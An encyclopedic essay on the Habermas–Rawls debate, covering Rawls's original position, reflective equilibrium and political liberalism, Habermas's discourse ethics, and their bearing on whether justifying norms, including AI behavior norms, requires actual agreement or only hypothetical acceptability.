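# Actual discourse or hypothetical acceptance: the Habermas–Rawls exchange and the justification of AI behavior norms

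## The question of agreement, and Rawls's answer from 1971 to 1993

The Habermas–Rawls exchange was a debate between the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas and the American philosopher John Rawls about what justifies the basic principles of a political order. *The Journal of Philosophy* published Habermas's criticism and Rawls's reply, which was about twice as long, in March 1995. Both men held that the state may enforce only principles to which the people living under them could agree. They disagreed about how to establish that such agreement is possible, and in particular about whether anyone has to ask those people. The question has since come up for companies that develop AI systems, because they need general rules for how the systems should act toward users and others. Proposals for grounding such rules range from philosophical argument to the verdicts of citizens' panels, in which ordinary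 people, usually drawn by lot, hear evidence, deliberate and reach a conclusion.

If agreement justifies a principle, must people really agree to it, or is it enough that they would? "Acceptance" means that people do agree to a principle. A principle has "hypothetical acceptability" if suitably described persons would accept it, whether or not anyone has asked them. "Actual discourse" is a real argument between people who challenge claims and defend them with reasons. The usual reading, that Habermas demanded actual discourse while Rawls was content with hypothetical acceptability, is only partly right, because Habermas's own principles refer to what people "could" agree to, and Rawls in 1995 described a last stage of justification that relies on agreement citizens have in fact reached.

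### What an agreement can do

An agreement can matter in three ways. It can bind those who made it. Ronald Dworkin, in *The Original Position* (1973), pointed out that a signed contract is itself an argument for enforcing its terms, so someone who misjudged his own interest when he signed still has to keep the bargain. An agreement can also be evidence. If landlords and tenants both accept a rule about deposits, that suggests the rule is fair, but its fairness depends on how it treats the two sides, and it could be fair even if nobody had accepted it. Finally, some philosophers hold that agreement constitutes rightness, so there is no separate fact for it to be evidence of. Similarly, the rightful winner of a fair lottery is whoever draws the winning ticket, and no other standard determines who should have won.

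Only the binding role plainly requires that the agreement took place. A real verdict can be evidence, but so can a good argument about what people would say. A philosopher who thinks that agreement constitutes rightness may mean an agreement among idealized persons that never occurs. Stark (2000), in *Hypothetical Consent and Justification*, used this distinction to defend hypothetical agreement against what she called the "standard indictment", the charge that such an agreement cannot create obligations. She argued that the charge fails against theories that treat hypothetical consent as the source of moral duties in general, because hardly anyone believes that the duty not to harm others depends on having consented to it. Political principles are more vulnerable to the charge, because the state enforces them and many people think that enforcement requires the consent of those subject to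 it.

Rawls (1921–2002) taught for most of his career at Harvard and worked almost entirely on justice. Habermas, born in 1929, came out of the Frankfurt School of social theory and wrote on language, law and the public sphere as well as on morality. Both started from Immanuel Kant. Kant had treated the social contract as an "idea of reason", a test in which a lawmaker asks whether a whole people could have agreed to a law. He had also held that a person should act only on a rule he could will everyone to follow. Rawls took over the hypothetical contract and made it more definite. Habermas took over the test of universal rules, but had everyone concerned apply it together in discussion instead of each person applying it alone. Neither was simply a Kantian, and Rawls wrote in a 1998 letter, reproduced in the expanded edition of his *Political Liberalism*, that it was "a serious mistake" to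 think his view was Kant's or similar to it.

### The original position

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1971) set out to make the social contract theory of Locke, Rousseau and Kant more abstract. In his version, people agree on principles for the "basic structure" of society (its constitution and main economic and social institutions) rather than on founding a state or choosing a form of government. He focused on the basic structure because it shapes what people can expect from life before they have done anything to deserve it. He called the imagined situation in which people choose these principles the original position. He called the theory "justice as fairness" because he reasoned that principles chosen in a fair situation are themselves fair.

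The parties to the contract are free, equal and rational, and each may make proposals and give reasons for them. Rawls defined their rationality narrowly, roughly as economists do, as taking effective means to given ends, because he wanted to avoid building controversial ethical claims into the starting point. He also made the parties mutually disinterested, meaning that in the original position no party gives up his own aims for another's. The parties need not be selfish people, and their aims may be religious or charitable.

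The veil of ignorance makes the choice of these self-concerned parties a test of justice. No party knows his class, social status, intelligence, strength or idea of the good life, or whether he is by temperament cautious or fond of risk. The parties also do not know how rich their society is or which generation they belong to. They do know general facts about economics, psychology and how societies work, and they know that resources are moderately scarce and that people's aims conflict. Rawls explained the veil's purpose with the example of taxes. A man who knew he was wealthy might find it rational to propose that taxes for welfare count as unjust, and a man who knew he was poor would propose the opposite. Behind the veil, they cannot tailor their proposals in this way because neither knows whether he is rich or poor.

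Ignorance on this scale could leave the parties with no basis for choosing. Rawls therefore assumed that they want more rather than less of what he called primary social goods, such as liberties, opportunities and income, which help with almost any plan of life. The parties compare a short list of traditional conceptions of justice, including the utilitarian principle that institutions should produce the greatest sum of advantages. Each conception must meet five formal conditions: it must contain no proper names, apply to everyone, be something everyone can know of, rank conflicting claims, and be the final court of appeal. These conditions exclude egoism, because "everyone is to serve my interests" refers to a particular person and "everyone may do as he pleases" does not rank conflicting claims, but they do not exclude any of the serious theories.

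Rawls argued that the parties would reject utilitarianism and choose two principles. The first gives every person the same basic liberties, such as the right to vote and freedom of conscience, speech and association. The second governs inequalities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* states that under this principle, positions must be open to all under fair equality of opportunity, and differences of income, wealth and power must work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. Rawls argued that the parties would reject utilitarianism because anyone behind the veil might turn out to be the loser, and a person concerned to protect his own prospects has no reason to accept a lasting loss merely because others gain more than he loses.

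This step is open to dispute. Rawls noted that the economist John Harsanyi had used a similar restriction on information in 1953 to develop a utilitarian theory. Dworkin reported that the philosopher John Mackie argued forcefully for the same result, that people in the original position would choose to maximize average welfare. Two careful reasoners can therefore apply much the same device and reach different principles. Because the parties are hypothetical, neither reasoner can ask them what they would choose, and each can only examine the other's reasoning.

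Because the parties in Rawls's original position do not know how they differ, and all are equally rational, the same arguments convince each of them. Rawls concluded that the agreement can be considered "from the standpoint of one person selected at random", a point that mattered a great deal to his later critics. He imagined a referee who carries proposals between the parties, forbids coalitions and announces when they have reached an understanding, but he called the referee superfluous because the parties' deliberations will all be alike. He described the original position as a viewpoint that anyone can adopt at any time by arguing under the right restrictions, rather than a gathering of all actual or possible persons. The procedure is therefore monological, meaning that one reasoner carries it out alone by imagining the standpoints of others. Dworkin observed that under these conditions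 it makes no difference whether each party has a veto, or even whether there is more than one party.

Rawls argued that if people with full knowledge of themselves had to agree unanimously, they would settle only a few obvious cases, and bargaining strength would settle the rest. He used an example from the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite, who had applied the theory of games to dividing playing time between two musicians, Matthew on the trumpet and Luke at the piano. Matthew would rather both played at once than neither, while Luke prefers silence to cacophony. Matthew can therefore make the more effective threat, and on Braithwaite's analysis he gets twenty-six evenings to Luke's seventeen. Rawls thought that something had clearly gone wrong, and that the analysis lacked a morally acceptable starting point. This is a good argument against bargaining from unequal positions, but it does not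 apply to the kind of agreement Habermas had in mind, an exchange of reasons from which the participants have excluded threats.

### Reflective equilibrium

The parties' choice depends on how the philosopher describes their situation, as Rawls openly acknowledged: "We want to define the original position so that we get the desired solution". A critic could read this as an admission that the device is rigged. Rawls's answer is reflective equilibrium, a method in which we revise both the description of the original position and our considered judgments about justice until the two fit together.

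One starting point is a set of general conditions on a fair choice that most people would grant, for example that nobody should be able to tailor principles to his own case. The other is a set of considered judgments, meaning moral convictions that a person has examined carefully and that his own interests are unlikely to have distorted. Rawls's standard example is the conviction that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust. He called such convictions "provisional fixed points". Most people are much less sure about the right distribution of wealth, and here they may hope that principles will guide them. The philosopher derives principles from the conditions and compares them with the judgments. Where they clash, he may either alter the description of the original position or withdraw a judgment. By going back and forth, he hopes to arrive at a description that is reasonable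 in itself and yields principles that match his judgments, "duly pruned and adjusted". This state is called reflective equilibrium, and further reflection can upset it.

The justification in this process lies in many considerations supporting one another. None of them is self-evident, and Rawls did not claim to have deduced his principles from necessary truths. The original position is therefore one part of the theory, not its foundation, and a person who finds its results intolerable may revise it.

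Dworkin asked what view of moral theory could make sense of reflective equilibrium. On what he called the natural model, moral convictions are like observations of an independent reality, and a theory of justice is like a theory of the solar system. Discarding a conviction because it does not fit the theory would then be cheating. A person who is otherwise a utilitarian but feels sure that slavery would be wrong even if it increased welfare would have to keep that conviction and wait for a better theory, as an astronomer keeps an observation that current theory cannot explain. Reflective equilibrium allows him to give it up. Dworkin concluded that Rawls must be working on a constructive model, in which people, especially officials with power over others, have a responsibility to act on a coherent public program they can state and defend. Judges do something similar when they look for a principle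 that fits the precedents and decides a new case.

In the constructive model, the results depend on the convictions one starts with. Dworkin noted that a group could apply the procedure to the convictions its members share, and that another group, or the same group at a later time, would then reach a different theory. He did not find this embarrassing, since the model is not meant to describe a moral reality. But it raises the question of whose judgments count. In *A Theory of Justice* Rawls wrote of what "we" are confident about, and he did not propose to investigate who shares these judgments. He also did not claim to have completed the process, and offered his version of the original position as the result of a "hypothetical course of reflection".

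### Dworkin's objection and the reply to it

Dworkin's essay is best known for its opening argument. He granted for the sake of argument that persons in the original position would choose the two principles, and asked why this should matter to anyone who was never in that position and agreed to nothing. He answered that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all", rather than a weaker kind of real contract.

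He gave the example of two poker players who discover in the middle of a hand that the deck is one card short. One proposes to throw the hand in, but the other refuses because he knows he is going to win and wants the pot. The first player may say, "You would have agreed to this rule if we had discussed it beforehand", and he may be right. But the refusing player has not broken any promise. The first player means that the rule is so fair and sensible that only someone with money at stake would resist it. If the refusing player could answer that claim, his supposed consent would add no further argument for him to answer.

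Hypothetical consent can fail to carry even this much weight. A man who did not know on Monday what his painting was worth would have sold it for $100. On Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. No court should force him to sell it for $100 on Wednesday on the ground that he would have accepted that price on Monday. Dworkin allowed that what someone would have agreed to is sometimes relevant, as when a doctor finds an unconscious man bleeding and asks whether he would want a transfusion. But that patient is inclined toward the treatment when the doctor acts. The argument from the original position has to justify imposing a principle on people who know their circumstances by appealing to what they would have chosen without that knowledge.

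A defender may reply that people should not use the knowledge they have gained. The owner of the painting may rely on its value, but talented or wealthy people ought not to rely on their advantages in choosing principles of justice, and the veil only stops them from doing so. Dworkin answered with a dilemma. Some real people, aware of their talents, would prefer principles that protect the worst-off less. If such principles are obviously unfair, one can reject them for that reason, without appealing to the original position. If they are not obviously unfair, the veil does more than remove unfair proposals. It changes which principles it is in the parties' interest to choose, so their choice is no guide to the interests of actual people.

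Rawls had partly anticipated the question. At the end of his first account of the original position, he asked why anyone should care about an agreement that nobody ever made. He answered that the conditions of the original position "are ones that we do in fact accept", or could come to accept after philosophical reflection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy develops the same reply. It describes the original position as a device for discovery and justification, which people use to work out what follows from convictions about fairness that they already hold. The device imposes no new obligations. If it represents these convictions correctly, people are committed to the resulting principles whether or not they agree to them.

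This is a sound answer to the charge about binding, because it gives up the claim that the imagined contract binds anybody. The original position collects reasons and shows what they jointly support. The argument now depends entirely on the conditions built into the choice and on the claim that people accept them, and critics have attacked both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists some of their complaints: the device leaves out beneficence, hides the parties' final aims from them, and takes no account of property rights that Robert Nozick and other libertarians think people hold before any social cooperation begins. An appeal to what the parties would choose cannot settle these disputes, because they are about how to describe the parties.

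Dworkin still saw a use for the original position, as a halfway point in a deeper theory, and he tried to work out what that theory must be. A contract gives each party a veto, which makes sense if individuals have rights that no goal can override. It would not make sense in a theory that puts an overall goal first, such as average welfare, because individuals could block the arrangement that best serves the goal, or in a theory that puts duties first, because self-interest would determine what the duties are. Since the veil prevents anyone from favoring a class, a talent or an ideal of life, he concluded that the right in question must be a right to equal concern and respect in the design of political institutions. On this reading, everyone has that right as a condition of admission to the original position, rather than by the parties' choice, and the procedure is a way of testing what it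 requires.

If Dworkin is right, agreement in Rawls's early theory does not bind anyone, and it is doubtful that it makes principles right either. Rawls did say that he wanted a fair procedure "so that any principles agreed to will be just", much as a lottery's result is fair because the draw is fair. But he also allowed us to revise the procedure when its results conflict with our considered judgments, whereas a lottery player who dislikes the result may not redesign the draw. The original position therefore looks more like a way to find out which principles equal respect supports.

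### Lasting disagreement and the political conception

By 1993 Rawls had come to think that *A Theory of Justice* (1971) had a serious gap. He had argued that a just society must be stable, in the sense that those who grow up in it come to support its principles. But he had assumed that its members would share much more than a conception of justice. As he explained in *Justice as Fairness* (2001), a late restatement of his theory, the citizens of the well-ordered society in the 1971 book all seem to accept the same comprehensive doctrine. A comprehensive doctrine is a religious, philosophical or moral view that covers much or all of life, such as Catholicism, utilitarianism or Kant's ethics.

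That assumption conflicts with the principles themselves. A society that guarantees freedom of conscience and thought will contain many comprehensive doctrines, and Rawls thought that disagreement among them is the normal result of free institutions and will not pass with time. Honest people can reason well and still reach different conclusions because of what he called the "burdens of judgment": evidence on deep questions is complex, concepts are vague, and people's life experiences affect how they weigh considerations. Rawls said that uniting a society around one doctrine, even a liberal one, would require the oppressive use of state power. He applied this to a full moral theory built on his own principles as well as to the Christianity of Aquinas or Luther.

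In his 1985 essay *Justice as Fairness: Political, Not Metaphysical*, Rawls extended the principle of toleration to philosophy itself. He argued that the public conception of justice should be independent, as far as possible, of controversial philosophical and religious doctrines. *Political Liberalism*, published in 1993, developed this idea at length. It centers on a political conception of justice, which Rawls called "free-standing". Such a conception applies in the first instance only to the basic structure of society, and its defenders state its values without drawing on any comprehensive doctrine. In doing so, they take no position on whether God exists or whether moral truths are objective, and they do not deny that other values hold in families, churches and friendships.

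Rawls justified this restraint by two features of political life. First, people enter a society by birth and usually leave it only by death, so living under its laws is not voluntary in the way that belonging to a church is. Second, political power is always coercive, and in a constitutional democracy it is the power of all citizens as a collective body, which they exercise over one another, including those who reject the reasons for a law. Rawls drew from this his liberal principle of legitimacy, which holds that the exercise of political power is fully proper only under a constitution whose essentials all citizens, as reasonable and rational, can endorse. The principle covers essentials such as basic rights and the structure of government, and does not require unanimity about every statute.

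Rawls argued that people with opposed doctrines can endorse the same essentials through an overlapping consensus, in which citizens agree on one political conception of justice, each from within his own comprehensive doctrine. A religious citizen may support freedom of conscience because he thinks forced faith is worthless, while an admirer of Kant may derive it from the value of autonomy. Each citizen's view has, in effect, two parts, and Rawls left individuals to decide how the political part relates to the rest.

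Rawls first worked out the political conception from the idea of fair cooperation among free and equal citizens, and only then asked whether it could win the support of the reasonable doctrines likely to endure. He tried to prevent "overlapping consensus" from being confused with consensus in ordinary politics, where somebody finds out what the existing groups want and looks for terms that all of them will tolerate. A conception reached in this way would be "political in the wrong way", he wrote. For example, he did not construct the list of primary goods by surveying the doctrines actually present in a society and roughly averaging what their adherents would demand. The two-part argument of the restatement follows the same order, with the parties in the original position provisionally selecting principles and then checking whether people who grow up under them would remain attached to them.

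Rawls held that a liberal conception is reasonable only if it can generate its own support by addressing each citizen's reason. He therefore did not treat stability as the merely practical problem of bringing people around, with penalties if need be, to a conception already settled on as correct. This gave the attitudes of real citizens a standing that they did not have in 1971, since a conception that could never win free support from people with different doctrines would fail as a conception of legitimate power. But the test is still about what citizens can endorse. In 1995 Habermas pressed the question of whether they must at some point actually have endorsed the conception, and Rawls replied by distinguishing three kinds of justification.

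### Who counts as reasonable

These formulas depend heavily on the word "reasonable." Rawls calls people reasonable if they are willing to propose fair terms of cooperation, to keep them when others do, and to accept that honest reasoners will go on disagreeing about the deepest questions. He distinguishes this from being rational, which means pursuing one's aims effectively. A clever tyrant may be very rational without being reasonable.

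In 1971 Rawls described the parties in the original position as merely rational and applied "reasonable" to the restrictions he placed on them, so that the veil of ignorance took the place of the sense of fairness that actual people have. The theory covered only beings who could enter such an agreement, those capable of having a conception of their good and a sense of justice, and Rawls said that it gave no account of how to behave toward animals and the rest of nature. In the later work he applies "reasonable" to citizens and their views instead of the conditions of the choice. The overlapping consensus is among reasonable comprehensive doctrines, and the principle of legitimacy refers to what citizens can endorse as reasonable and rational. In the restatement, he drops universal acceptance from the definition of a well-ordered society. A society now qualifies if citizens who hold reasonable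 doctrines generally endorse the political conception and if unreasonable doctrines do not become strong enough to undermine just institutions.

The people outside this circle are those who want to use the state to enforce their whole view of the truth. Rawls's example is someone who rejects constitutional government on the ground that there is no salvation outside the church, a doctrine Pope Boniface VIII proclaimed in 1302. The political liberal replies that it is unreasonable to impose this doctrine with a power that belongs equally to citizens who reject it, without claiming that the doctrine is false. A believer may also hold his own religion to be true and still think it wrong to enforce it. In a 1997 essay included in the expanded edition of *Political Liberalism*, Rawls described a reasonable doctrine as one that accepts a constitutional democratic regime and its idea of legitimate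 law. The political liberal does not engage with those who see politics as a struggle between friend and foe, or as a struggle "to win the world for the whole truth".

Rawls did not exclude doctrines merely for being illiberal in their own teaching. In his 1998 letter, he named Catholicism since the Second Vatican Council and much of Protestantism, Judaism and Islam as able to support a constitutional democracy, and excepted only fundamentalism. Unreasonable people have no say in whether the principles of justice are justified, but they keep the protection of the law. Those principles determine how far a society should tolerate unreasonable doctrines.

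Rawls's definition of reasonable persons partly guarantees his result. If reasonable persons are by definition those who accept fair terms, it is unsurprising that all of them can endorse fair terms. The definition does not mention Rawls's two principles, and by 1997 he spoke of a family of reasonable liberal conceptions, of which his own was only one, so a person can be reasonable in his sense and reject his views about income and wealth. But the definition does fix in advance which refusals count. If a third of a country rejected some constitutional essential, we could not conclude from that number alone that the essential was illegitimate, because the dissenters might all be people who wish to impose a creed. They might equally be people who accept fair terms and have found a fault in the principle that its author overlooked. To learn their reasons, a philosopher can try to imagine them,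 as Rawls did, or ask the dissenters.

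## Habermas's demand for real discourse, 1983 to 1992

For Habermas, part of justifying a norm is asking the people who disagree with it. He developed this view, called discourse ethics, with the philosopher Karl-Otto Apel and presented it in *Moral Consciousness and Communicative Action*, a collection of essays published in German in 1983. A second collection, *Justification and Application* (German 1991), revised and extended the view. A norm here is a general rule about how people should act, such as the rule that they must keep their promises. Habermas calls a norm valid if it deserves recognition, and he uses "valid" for norms roughly as other people use "true" for statements. A village may therefore accept a rule for centuries without the rule being valid.

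### What people presuppose when they argue

Most of the time people follow shared norms without discussing them. When someone breaks a promise, others ask him to explain himself or apologize, and his answer usually settles the matter. If the disagreement persists, they may ask why the norm should hold at all. Habermas reserved the word "discourse" for argument of this kind, in which people give reasons to convince everyone taking part.

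Many conversations about rules are not of this kind. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas (1929—2026)*, neighbors on a rural road discuss how to deal with snow and agree to take turns clearing it. A wealthy recluse there might instead call the mayor and hint that he could withhold a campaign donation. Either method may clear the road, but the recluse fixes his goal before he calls and uses the mayor to reach it, while the neighbors may learn from one another that they had misjudged what they wanted.

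Habermas held that anyone who argues seriously has to make certain assumptions about the discussion. The four most important are that it excludes nobody who could make a relevant contribution, that all have an equal chance to contribute, that all mean what they say, and that only the strength of reasons moves them to agree or disagree. The 1983 book has a more detailed list, which he borrowed from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*. Under its rules, everyone able to speak and act may take part, question any assertion, introduce any assertion, and express attitudes, desires and needs. No coercion, from inside or outside the discussion, may stop anyone from using these rights.

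Habermas tried to identify such rules by looking for statements that defeat themselves. Suppose a committee announces that it convinced itself a policy was fair by keeping the policy's opponents out of the room. The committee has admitted that it never heard the reasons most likely to change its mind, so it can hardly claim that reasons convinced it. Habermas claimed only that this kind of test helps us find the rules, whereas Apel hoped it could supply an ultimate justification of ethics.

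Real discussions seldom satisfy all these conditions. Habermas claimed only that participants must suppose their discussion comes close enough, because otherwise they would have no reason to treat its result as justified. If a tenants' association votes unanimously for a rule and then learns that the tenants in one building never received notice of the meeting, even those who voted for the rule have much less reason to treat it as justified.

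A skeptic might refuse to argue. Habermas replied that nobody can do this for long, because members of modern societies have no workable way to coordinate their lives without speech in which they can be asked to justify what they say. This necessity is weaker than the one Kant claimed for his principles, because it depends on facts about how people live. Even if Habermas was right, it follows only that people cannot avoid the presuppositions of argument. He still had to show that a moral principle follows from those presuppositions.

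### From the presuppositions to a moral principle

Habermas stated two principles. One is the discourse principle, (D). In its 1983 version, norms can claim validity only if they "meet (or could meet) with the approval of all" affected persons as participants in a practical discourse, meaning a discourse about how to act.

Participants test norms with the universalization principle, (U). In Habermas's 1983 version, a norm is valid only if everyone affected can accept the consequences and side effects that its general observance is likely to have for the satisfaction of everyone's interests, and prefers these consequences to those of the known alternatives. In a later version, a norm is valid "if and only if" everyone concerned could jointly and freely accept the foreseeable consequences and side effects of its general observance for "the interests and value ...". The later wording makes such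 acceptance sufficient for validity as well as necessary.

A norm might permit people to break a promise whenever something better comes along. To apply (U), the participants consider what would happen if everyone followed this norm and ask whether each person could accept the results, including those who depend most on other people's promises. Habermas compared (U) to the principle of induction, which scientists use to move from particular observations to a general law. The participants use (U) in a similar way, to move from a norm's effects on particular people to the claim that it is right for all.

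(U) applies only to moral questions, which concern what is equally in everyone's interest. In *Justification and Application*, Habermas distinguished these from ethical questions about what kind of life is good for a person or community, such as whether nursing is the right profession for someone, and from pragmatic questions about the best means to an end. Only moral norms bind everyone, so only they need everyone's agreement. Several critics, including Seyla Benhabib and Hilary Putnam, argued that he could not keep moral and ethical questions apart, because people's values shape what they count as their interests. Habermas partly conceded this when he added "value-orientations" to (U).

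In 1983 Habermas proposed to derive (U) from the rules of discourse and a weak idea of what it means to justify a norm. The derivation has a gap, because a utilitarian can grant everyone an equal right to argue about a norm without granting anyone a veto over it. Suppose a hospital board is discussing who should receive scarce donor organs. It lets everyone speak, including the patients, hears every objection and allows no pressure. One member argues that the organs should go wherever they will add the most years of life in total, even though some patients will then never receive one. She has broken no rule of discourse. Under (U) her proposal is invalid unless those patients could accept it too, but their equal right to speak does not show that the norm must be acceptable to them.

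The second premise has to close the gap. If it means only that a justification consists of good reasons, the utilitarian can accept it and the gap remains. If it means that one must justify a norm to each person it affects, (U) may well follow, but the premise already contains the moral content.

Almost none of Habermas's followers or critics think the derivation succeeds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names William Rehg as one possible exception. Habermas himself gradually gave up the claim to a formal proof. He later presented (U) as a hypothesis that best explains the moral norms people already recognize, and he supported it with his theory of how modern societies developed. He also reversed the order of the argument, so that (D) came first and (U) followed from it. In 1986, Benhabib had proposed dropping (U), keeping (D), and openly basing it on two moral premises, universal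 respect and "egalitarian reciprocity".

Habermas wanted a deeper foundation than the settled convictions of one political culture, which he thought were all that Rawls's reflective equilibrium could offer. If discourse ethics rests on the conviction that a norm must be acceptable to everyone it affects, its starting point is closer to Rawls's than Habermas intended. The two would still differ over how to find out what people could accept.

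### Why imagined discourse is not enough

In his 1983 essay on discourse ethics, Habermas wrote that each individual is the last court of appeal on what is in his own interest, and that nothing protects him better against others' distorted views of his interests than taking part in the discourse himself. Someone who applies (U) alone, by imagining how a norm would affect everybody else, can misjudge those interests even if he is careful. Suppose the manager of a care home wants a fair rule about locking the doors at night. He imagines himself in each resident's position, concludes that they value safety above everything, and locks the doors at nine. If he had asked, some of them would have told him that they would gladly accept more risk for an evening walk.

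People can also be wrong about their own needs. A resident may say that she wants no visitors because she does not want to be a burden, then talk with the other residents and come to doubt that asking for company burdens anyone. People learn the words for describing their needs from their culture, and Habermas thought that others must be able to question these descriptions. A person who reasons alone has only his own vocabulary for describing his needs and everyone else's.

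Habermas allowed for both arguments, although the first gives each person the last word about her interests and the second lets other people correct her. Others may offer the resident a different account of what she wants, but only she can accept it. In *Morality and Ethical Life*, Habermas (1988) wrote that agreement in discourse depends both on each individual's inalienable right to say yes or no and on each individual's overcoming his egocentric viewpoint. For the second condition he drew on the American philosopher G. H. Mead, who had asked anyone making a moral judgment to put herself in the place of everyone the decision would affect. Mead's judge could do this privately, but Habermas wanted all the participants to do it together and aloud, so that each could tell the others when they had imagined her situation wrongly.

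Habermas's remaining argument concerns bias. He thought Kant could let each individual test his principles alone only because Kant assumed that rational beings would reach the same results. Without that assumption, a lone reasoner has to check his judgment with the same outlook that produced it. Habermas applied this worry to his own work, saying that a moral philosopher must prove that his principle does not merely reflect the prejudices of "the adult, white, well-educated, western male of today".

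The argument about interests seems the strongest of these, since it applies whenever people make rules for others whose lives they do not know well. The argument about bias is weaker than it looks, because a group whose members share a prejudice is no more likely to notice it than one of them alone. It therefore supports discussion only among people who think differently.

### The charge against Rawls

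Habermas criticized Rawls on the same ground in 1983. Rawls had said that one party in the original position can stand for all. Habermas reasoned that any individual, including the philosopher, could then justify a society's basic norms alone. He objected that Rawls therefore presented his principles as the results of a theory he was qualified to construct, when he should have offered them as one participant's contribution to a public argument. Habermas later complained of theorists who design the norms of a well-ordered society "on the drafting table" and then measure real societies against the design. Thomas McCarthy, in his introduction to the English edition of Habermas's *Moral Consciousness and Communicative Action* (1990), wrote that arguments in a theoretician's mind are "no substitute for real discourse".

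Habermas also considered the veil of ignorance unnecessary as a guard against self-serving proposals, because people who argue seriously already suppose that only the better argument should count. His approach has the advantage that participants know who they are and can report how a rule affects them. But this supposition gives less protection than the veil, which makes Rawls's parties unable to favor themselves. A participant in a real discussion may sincerely believe that his case for low taxes has nothing to do with his income, and someone else then has to notice the connection and point it out.

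The charge that the original position is monological is correct, but how much it damages Rawls depends on what he used the device for. McCarthy acknowledged that Rawls meant it as an indirect way of representing moral ideas and never as a picture of how moral people reason with one another. Habermas wanted such a picture, and he took up the charge again in 1995.

Other critics believed that Habermas had not escaped abstraction either. Stella Gaon, in *Pluralizing Universal "Man"*, argued that he can defend the rationality of his moral principle only by presupposing an "abstract and decidedly unencumbered" participant. Benhabib, at first a supporter of discourse ethics, made a related objection. She argued that its participants consider other people in general terms and lose sight of the particular person and of the care that people owe to those close to them. Her objection applies best to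 discourse that a philosopher has only imagined, and is much weaker if participants actually exchange perspectives with particular people, as Habermas required.

### What "could" leaves open

Both of Habermas's principles refer to possible agreement. In the 1983 version of (D), the phrase "meet (or could meet)" covers both actual and possible agreement. By 1992 he had dropped the reference to actual agreement and defined valid norms as those "to which all possibly affected persons could agree as participants in rational discourse".

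On this wording, a real agreement is not enough to make a norm valid, because the people who reached it may have lacked information, time, or the courage to object. A real agreement is not clearly necessary either. If everyone could agree to a ban on torture in a rational discourse, the ban is valid even if nobody has ever held the discussion. Dworkin's objection that a hypothetical contract is no contract then seems to apply to Habermas as much as to Rawls.

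The number of people involved makes the difficulty worse. A moral norm may affect everyone alive and people not yet born, and no real discussion can include them all. Habermas therefore allowed "advocatory" discourses, in which participants speak for the absent by imagining their points of view. In the extreme case, two people might discuss a norm on behalf of all humanity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such a dialogue hardly differs from one person's reflection, and Habermas can no longer claim that it yields better knowledge. This seems right about the absent, since two people may know no more about the unborn than one does. It is less convincing about the two participants, because each can still raise an objection the other had not thought of and correct what the other says about her.

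The philosopher Christopher McMahon raised a related problem in 2000 by asking what it means for people to judge a norm together. It might mean that each person decides for himself whether the norm serves everyone and the judgments happen to coincide, but then every participant could have reached the verdict alone. In a stronger sense, which McMahon attributed to Habermas, only the joint verdict counts. McMahon thought this incoherent because everyone would have to suspend judgment until everyone else had voted, so nobody would have a reason to judge from his own perspective. He also argued that anyone who broke a norm would withdraw his agreement and so cancel the norm that others wanted to criticize him for breaking. Habermas can avoid this last result by insisting that a norm's validity depends on what people could agree to in a rational discourse, which a thief's present refusal does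 not change, but only by making the verdict that people actually reach less important.

Habermas answered that someone who asserts in a real discourse that a norm is right claims that the reasons for it would convince anyone affected, not just those present. He can support this claim only by arguing with the people he can reach, and a new argument or participant may overturn the result. Kohn (2000), in *Language, Power, and Persuasion*, noted that Habermas explicitly granted that any actual consensus is fallible and open to revision.

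A norm may be valid although nobody has discussed it, but people may treat it as justified only after a real and open discourse. Similarly, a drug may be safe before anybody has tested it, but a company is not entitled to say so until it has run a trial, and a later trial may prove the company wrong. The comparison fails in one respect, because a drug's safety is a fact about bodies that no agreement can change, whereas Habermas recognized no comparable moral fact behind agreement on a norm. He eventually wrote that "ideally warranted assertability is what we mean by moral validity". On this view, agreement under ideal conditions constitutes rightness, and the agreements people actually reach are evidence of it. Philosophers still dispute whether he can hold this position without reducing morality to consensus.

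If real agreement is evidence, its weight depends on how closely the discussion approached the conditions, so a badly run meeting may provide weaker evidence than a careful book. (D) is also better at exposing invalid norms than at certifying valid ones. One affected person with a good reason to refuse is enough to refute the claim that all could agree, but even after a thousand people have agreed, the next might object. A refusal without a good reason does not refute the claim, because (D) concerns people who respond to reasons. Habermas therefore discounted some dissent, as Rawls did with his idea of the reasonable, but he expected the participants to determine through argument which refusals rest on reasons.

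### From moral discourse to lawmaking

Moral discourse can settle only a few of the questions a modern society has to decide, because it requires reasons that everyone could accept, and people with different ways of life will find such reasons for few norms. In *Between Facts and Norms* (German 1992, English 1996), Habermas left much of the rest to law. A parliament can set a pension age by a deadline, and courts can enforce the statute against people who remain unconvinced. But Habermas did not think a law deserves obedience merely because the state can enforce it.

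He therefore made (D) a general principle for all norms of action, neutral between morality and law. For moral norms it takes the form of (U). For law it becomes the principle of democracy, under which a statute is legitimate only if all citizens can assent to it in a lawmaking process that proceeds by discourse and is itself established by law. The participants are now the members of one legal community. Besides giving moral reasons, they may argue about what suits their shared way of life or which means are efficient, and they may bargain on fair terms where their interests conflict.

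Such a process needs legal guarantees, including rights to speak, to form associations and to vote. These rights, which courts can protect, correspond to some of the conditions that speakers in the 1983 theory merely had to presuppose. The process also needs a way to reach decisions on time. Habermas accepted majority rule and treated a majority decision as a pause in a continuing discussion. The minority goes along with the decision for now, on condition that it may keep arguing and has a real chance of becoming the majority.

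Habermas divided the work of discussion between two levels. In the informal public sphere, which includes the press, associations, social movements and ordinary conversation, people notice problems, find words for them and argue about what to do. Because they make no binding decisions there, they are free to raise any subject and to change their minds. The legislature takes up the problems that have gained attention, examines proposals under formal rules and turns some of them into law. He observed that intellectuals, concerned citizens and movements outside the state had raised most of the great issues of recent decades, such as the nuclear arms race, environmental damage and the demands of feminism, and had kept pressing until parliaments and parties responded.

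He had sketched this two-level model thirty years earlier. In *The Structural Transformation of the Public Sphere* (1962), he described eighteenth-century salons where people tried to discuss common concerns as equals, and he argued that commercial mass media had later turned ideas into commodities. In *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), he hoped mainly that grassroots movements would defend the public sphere against markets and bureaucracies, which commentators called the "siege model". In the 1992 book, citizens can also influence the state from the public sphere, as long as elections and parliamentary debate carry their arguments into legislation.

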